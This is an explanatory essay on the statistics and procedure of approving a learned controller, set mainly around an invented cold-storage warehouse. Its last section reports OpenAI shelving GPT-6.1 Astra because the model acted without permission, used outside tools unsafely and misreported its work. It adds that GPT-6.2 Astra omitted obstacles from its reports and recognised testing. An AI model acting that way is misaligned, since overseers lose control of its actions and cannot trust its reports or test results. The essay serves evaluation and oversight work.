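The board of the hypothetical warehouse now has signed statements from the owners, an audited list of limits and the results of several thousand simulated days. It can release the learned controller, reject it or ask for more evidence. The old thermostat still runs the building, so the only loss from waiting is the electricity that a better controller might have saved.

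### An order of checks

Cheap checks should usually come first, because finding a fault on paper saves the cost of training. But a cheap check that rarely finds a fault can wait. If the checks find faults independently and work stops at the first fault, engineers can minimise the expected cost by dividing each check's cost by its chance of finding a fault, then running the checks in order from the lowest result to the highest.

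Suppose a paper review of the reward costs $500 and finds a fault 30% of the time, while a simulation study costs $20,000 and finds one 40% of the time. If checking stops once a fault is found, starting with the paper review costs $14,500 on average, and starting with the simulation costs $20,300.

For the invented warehouse, the order might be:

| Check | What can veto release | Who signs | Where a failure sends the work |
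|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and horizon, on paper | A wrong ranking of two weeks, or worse odds than an owner accepted | Each outcome owner | The reward or the horizon |
| Constraint audit | A limit without an owner, or limits that conflict | The owner of each limit | The constraints |
| Simulator against old records | Temperatures or bills that the simulator can't reproduce | Operations manager | The simulator |
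| Adversarial scenarios | An unacceptable result that the thermostat would have avoided | The owner of that result | The reward if it favours the bad run, otherwise the training |
| Count of failures in fresh runs | Too few clean runs for the odds the owners signed | An engineer who didn't build the controller | More runs, or the training |
| Shadow running | Commands the equipment can't carry out | Operations manager | The software or the simulator |
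| Limited control | A broken limit, or more takeovers than agreed | The board | The earliest check that should have caught it |

Passing one check isn't enough to approve release, but failing one can block it, even if the controller passes later checks. The owners write down the pass mark for each check before they see any results. After a repair, the engineers repeat every check from that point on, since retraining can introduce new faults. The safety officer for the people who load the trucks can veto release at any stage. The board signs last, and its signature covers one frozen version of the controller.

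### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the controller has a probability *p* of losing the stock in any week, and the weeks are independent. The probability of *n* clean weeks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest loss rate consistent with *n* clean weeks is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

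By the rule of three, a controller that runs for 1,000 weeks without losing the stock could still have a loss rate as high as 0.3% a week, at 95% confidence. A controller that loses the stock in 0.1% of weeks has a 37% chance of passing this test, so a pass can't rule out that rate. Ruling it out takes about 3,000 weeks without a loss.

The quality manager signed a limit of 1% a year, which is about 0.019% a week. Showing that the controller meets this limit takes about 15,500 weeks, or 298 years, without spoilage. If the stock spoils once during the test, about 24,500 weeks are needed. Only a simulator can run that many weeks, so the test can only show that the simulated loss rate is within the limit. If the simulated compressor never fails, that rate excludes losses from compressor failures.

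The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the simulator replays ten years of recorded weather, which contain 520 different weeks. A test of 3,000 simulated weeks then uses each one about six times. If losses depend only on the weather, the engineers have at most 520 independent observations, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The bound is weaker still if hot weeks come in clusters.

Retesting after each repair also weakens the evidence. Suppose the engineers submit ten versions, all of which would lose the stock in 0.1% of weeks, and test each on 3,000 new weeks. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the total chance at 5%, they can allow each version only a 0.5% chance of passing, which requires about 5,300 weeks without a loss per version. Testing every version on the same weeks is worse, because the engineers then repair the controller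 for those particular weeks.

If the engineers know what causes losses, they need fewer runs. Suppose the hazard analysis and the scenario search indicate that only a heat wave can spoil the stock, and that 2% of weeks have one. To meet the manager's limit, the loss rate in those weeks has to be below about 1%. Showing this takes about 310 heat-wave weeks without a loss, instead of 15,500 ordinary weeks. But if heat waves become twice as common, the yearly risk doubles, and the calculation leaves out any other cause of loss.

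### High reward and unsafe landings

The bound only covers tests with no failures. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, use a rule that also works when some runs fail. A simulated landing counts as safe only if the craft touches down close enough to the target, slowly enough, nearly level and on both legs. The rule then calculates the probability that the controller's true rate of safe landings, *p*_π, is at least the required rate *p*₀:

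$$q_n=P(p_\pi\ge p_0\mid D_n)=1-F_{\text{Beta}}(p_0;\;1+S_n,\;1+F_n)$$

*D*ₙ is the record of *n* landings, *S*ₙ and *F*ₙ are the numbers of safe and unsafe ones, and *F*_Beta is the cumulative beta distribution. The formula assumes that, before any landings, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Jiang and Yang set *p*₀ at 95%. They approve a controller if *q*ₙ reaches 0.95, reject it if *q*ₙ falls to 0.05, and otherwise keep testing. They run at least 30 landings and at most 100.

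The rule was applied to 12 controllers, saved at different points in training with two standard algorithms. Reward generally rose during training, but some runs with high rewards still ended in unsafe landings. Longer training didn't always make landings safer. With one algorithm, the share of safe landings fell from 94.1% after 7 million training steps to 87.2% after 8 million.

After 10 million steps, the share of safe landings was 95.7%, just above the requirement, so a simple pass mark would have approved the controller. But *q*ₙ was only 0.57, so the rule required more landings. If the share stayed at 95.7%, approval would take roughly 2,700 landings. The rule rejected nine of the controllers, left two undecided and approved one, which landed safely 99% of the time.

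Jiang and Yang report that the approved controller passed after 74 landings, which doesn't fit their stated rule. Under that rule, a controller would pass after 58 landings if none were unsafe, or after 92 if one was. Their final probability for the approved controller, 0.9645, is correct for 99 safe landings out of 100, so the error doesn't affect the main comparison.

A more important limitation is that the requirement allows one unsafe landing in 20, which nobody would accept from an aircraft. Jiang and Yang chose a simple two-dimensional simulator to study the method, and they leave it to later work to determine how often the rule would approve a bad controller. For the invented warehouse's much stricter limit, their formula requires almost the same number of clean weeks as the rule of three.

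### Evaluating a controller from old records

Engineers can also estimate how a new policy would have done from records of an old one, without running it. The usual method gives each recorded run a weight:

$$\rho=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

π is the new policy and π_b is the one that produced the records. Runs count for more if the new policy would have been more likely to produce them. If the old policy never took some action, the records contain no evidence about it. The thermostat in the invented warehouse follows fixed rules, so its records can't show what happens when a controller does something else.

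Even with some variety in the records, few runs match the new controller's actions for long. If the old system chose the same cooling level in 95% of hours, at random, only about one recorded week in 5,500 would match throughout. Engineers can weight each hour's reward by the actions up to that hour, so that Monday's bill still counts if Tuesday's actions differ. This weighting helps less with spoiled stock, which depends on a long series of actions.

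Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound that the policy's true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$V_{lb}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\hat V_n-\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N-1}\sum_{n,n'}(\hat V_n-\hat V_{n'})^2}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

The first term is the average estimate over *N* runs, the second is larger when the estimates vary more, and *b* is the highest possible value. In the invented warehouse, the value of a week can vary by $400,000. With 200 recorded weeks and 95% confidence, the last term alone lowers the bound by about $17,300 a week. The old thermostat's electricity costs about $1,000 a week, so the bound can't show that a new policy would save money.

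The estimate also depends on the reward. The controller's first reward scores a week with spoiled stock above one with a very high electricity bill. An evaluation with that reward would favour the policy that spoils the stock, and more records would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

Prasad and colleagues ask which rewards the data can support. They accept a reward if the resulting policy's estimated score is close both to the score of the recorded behaviour and to the estimate's lower bound. They developed this method for decisions such as when to take patients off a ventilator, where trying out a policy is dangerous. If a proposed reward leads to behaviour far from past practice, they think the designer more likely left out a constraint than wanted the change.

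Failing the test is a useful warning, but the test can reject improvements. In the paper's simple map example, the strictest version of the first test accepted only the reward that had produced the recorded behaviour. The thermostat in the invented warehouse did not take cost into account, so a test like this might reject a reward for the savings that the owners want. An owner whose reward fails should look for better evidence before replacing it with one that is easier to evaluate.

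### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived. The researchers estimated that its policy was better on average than the doctors' decisions, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

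The second finding is weak evidence, because doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, partly for reasons missing from the records. Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations may have been less ill. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned that such estimates can depend on a few patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined what the system recommended for individual patients and challenged the claim that it had learned the best treatment.

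In 2022, a team that included Komorowski defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and counted how often the AI Clinician and the doctors made decisions that could cause them. The AI Clinician made fewer such decisions than the doctors for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage these decisions and trained a new version, which made fewer of them. A doctor can check these counts more easily than one overall score, but they still rely on old records. Finding out whether the advice saves lives requires a trial comparing patients whose doctors receive it with patients whose doctors don't.

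### Algorithms that can return no policy

Ordinary training always returns a policy, even when the data are too poor to support one. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2019, which they named Seldonian algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function *g* that is positive when a policy breaks a limit, and chooses an acceptable probability of error δ. The algorithm *a*, which turns data *D* into a policy, then has to satisfy:

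$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

A typical version divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose a promising policy and the second to calculate an upper confidence bound on *g* for that policy. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It keeps the two parts separate because a policy chosen for doing well on some data tends to look too good on the same data. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on predicting students' grades without bias between men and women, and on insulin dosing in a simulator.

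Suppose the invented warehouse's engineers keep 100 recorded weeks for the second part. Even if these were a perfect sample of the new policy's behaviour, 100 clean weeks would only show that the loss rate is below about 3% a week. The quality manager's limit is 0.019%, so the algorithm would return no policy and the engineers would keep the thermostat. A limit on the average electricity bill is much easier to test with 100 weeks, because every week provides evidence about it.

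The guarantee covers only the limits the user writes down. It holds only if future conditions resemble the data and the confidence bound is valid for the amount of data available. If engineers respond to "No Solution Found" by changing the settings and trying again on the same second part of the data, they lose the guarantee, as they do when they retest a repaired controller on the same weeks.

### Writing down the argument

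The board needs to see how this evidence fits together, and an assurance case can show that. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence and assumptions.

For the invented warehouse, the main claim might be that the yearly chance of losing the stock is below 1%. One smaller claim is that losses are rare enough in the simulator, and the evidence is 15,500 simulated weeks without a loss. Another is that the simulator predicts the temperature near the door, and the evidence is measurements taken there. If those measurements cover only winter, the board can see that the argument fails for summer and that more simulated weeks would not fix it.

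Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building such arguments about machine learning. It covers the work from safety requirements through data and training to deployment, but they designed it for systems that learn from labelled examples. AMLAS-RL, published in 2025, adapts it to reinforcement learning as an iterative process, in which developers can return to another stage because of what they find at one. Its example, a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision, shows how to organise an argument but not whether systems with such arguments have fewer accidents.

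### Shadow running, advice and limited control

In shadow running, the learned controller receives live data and chooses actions, but the old thermostat still controls the store. Engineers can find sensor dropouts, wrong units and impossible commands without risking the stock. Like the old records, though, shadow running doesn't show the results of the learned controller's own choices, because the thermostat keeps the store at −18 °C even when the learned controller would have let it warm to −16 °C.

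Next, the controller can advise an operator, who decides whether to follow the advice. Disagreements are useful evidence, especially when the operator gives a reason. The engineers can check whether operators have begun to copy the advice by sometimes asking for their choice before showing them the controller's.

The controller can then run the store alone in mild weather, with the thermostat controlling it on hot days. The team at the chiller plants alternated days between the old and new controllers so that both faced similar conditions, which made the comparison fairer. A cold store may need to run each controller for more than a day at a time, since the temperature one controller leaves behind affects the next.

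A 12-week trial with no losses is still consistent with a loss rate of up to about 22% a week, so it can't show that losses are rare. But it can test the simulator. If the simulated store warms by 1 degree an hour with the cooling off and the real one warms by 1.3, the engineers have to correct the simulator and count the failures again. When the board decides whether to let the controller run the store on hot days, it should ask how closely the simulator matched the real store on the hottest days of the trial, including those when the thermostat was in charge.

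The board also needs a way to return to the old rules, called rollback, and the engineers should rehearse it. Switching software takes seconds, but cooling a store takes hours. If the store is at −16 °C on a hot day, rolling back after the 2 p.m. deadline for full cooling won't save the stock. A forecast that the store won't be cold enough by 4 p.m. therefore has to trigger rollback, because an alarm at −15 °C would come too late.

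### Changes that reopen the decision

Gilbert and colleagues argue that documents about a fixed model aren't enough for a system that changes in use, because the effects of successive updates can undermine earlier efforts to limit harm. They want designers to record what they expect from the learning algorithm and what evidence would prove them wrong. For the invented warehouse, the record could also state which checks each change requires:

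| Change | Repeat the checks from |
|---|---|
| New prices in the reward, discount factor, time step or kind of stock | Reward and horizon, on paper |
| New electricity contract | Constraint audit |
| New compressor, or a thermometer in a different place | Simulator against old records |
| Retraining or a new learning algorithm, with the same specification | Adversarial scenarios |
| New software that leaves the policy unchanged | Shadow running |

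The chiller plants' networks retrained daily, so the controller was slightly different each day. An owner who wants nightly retraining can't repeat months of trials every night. One solution is to allow retraining only if a fixed, thoroughly validated filter restricts the controller's actions to keep the store within its temperature limits. A new policy could still waste electricity or wear out the compressor, so the engineers should also run a shorter set of automatic tests each night and keep the previous version if the new one fails.

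### The release that OpenAI cancelled

An update can improve one kind of behaviour and make another worse. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. Although the model doesn't control a physical process, OpenAI still had to decide whether it would stay within the limits its users set.

OpenAI had reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a September 2026 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

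On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not accurately disclose what it had done.

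Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A single average score could have hidden the decline behind this improvement. All three reports draw on the Wall Street Journal's account, and none gives a failure rate or a pass mark, so they don't show how far the model fell short.

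OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and continue refining the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, which it had paused after security incidents, and had cut off the models' internet access.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety findings for the new version. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Accurate reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI judged it by a different one.

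OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, its clean runs aren't a sample of how it will behave in use, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply there. A cooling controller can also behave differently in tests, for a simpler reason, without recognising that it is being tested. If the simulated thermometer never drops out, the controller may have learned to rely on readings that the real one sometimes fails to send.
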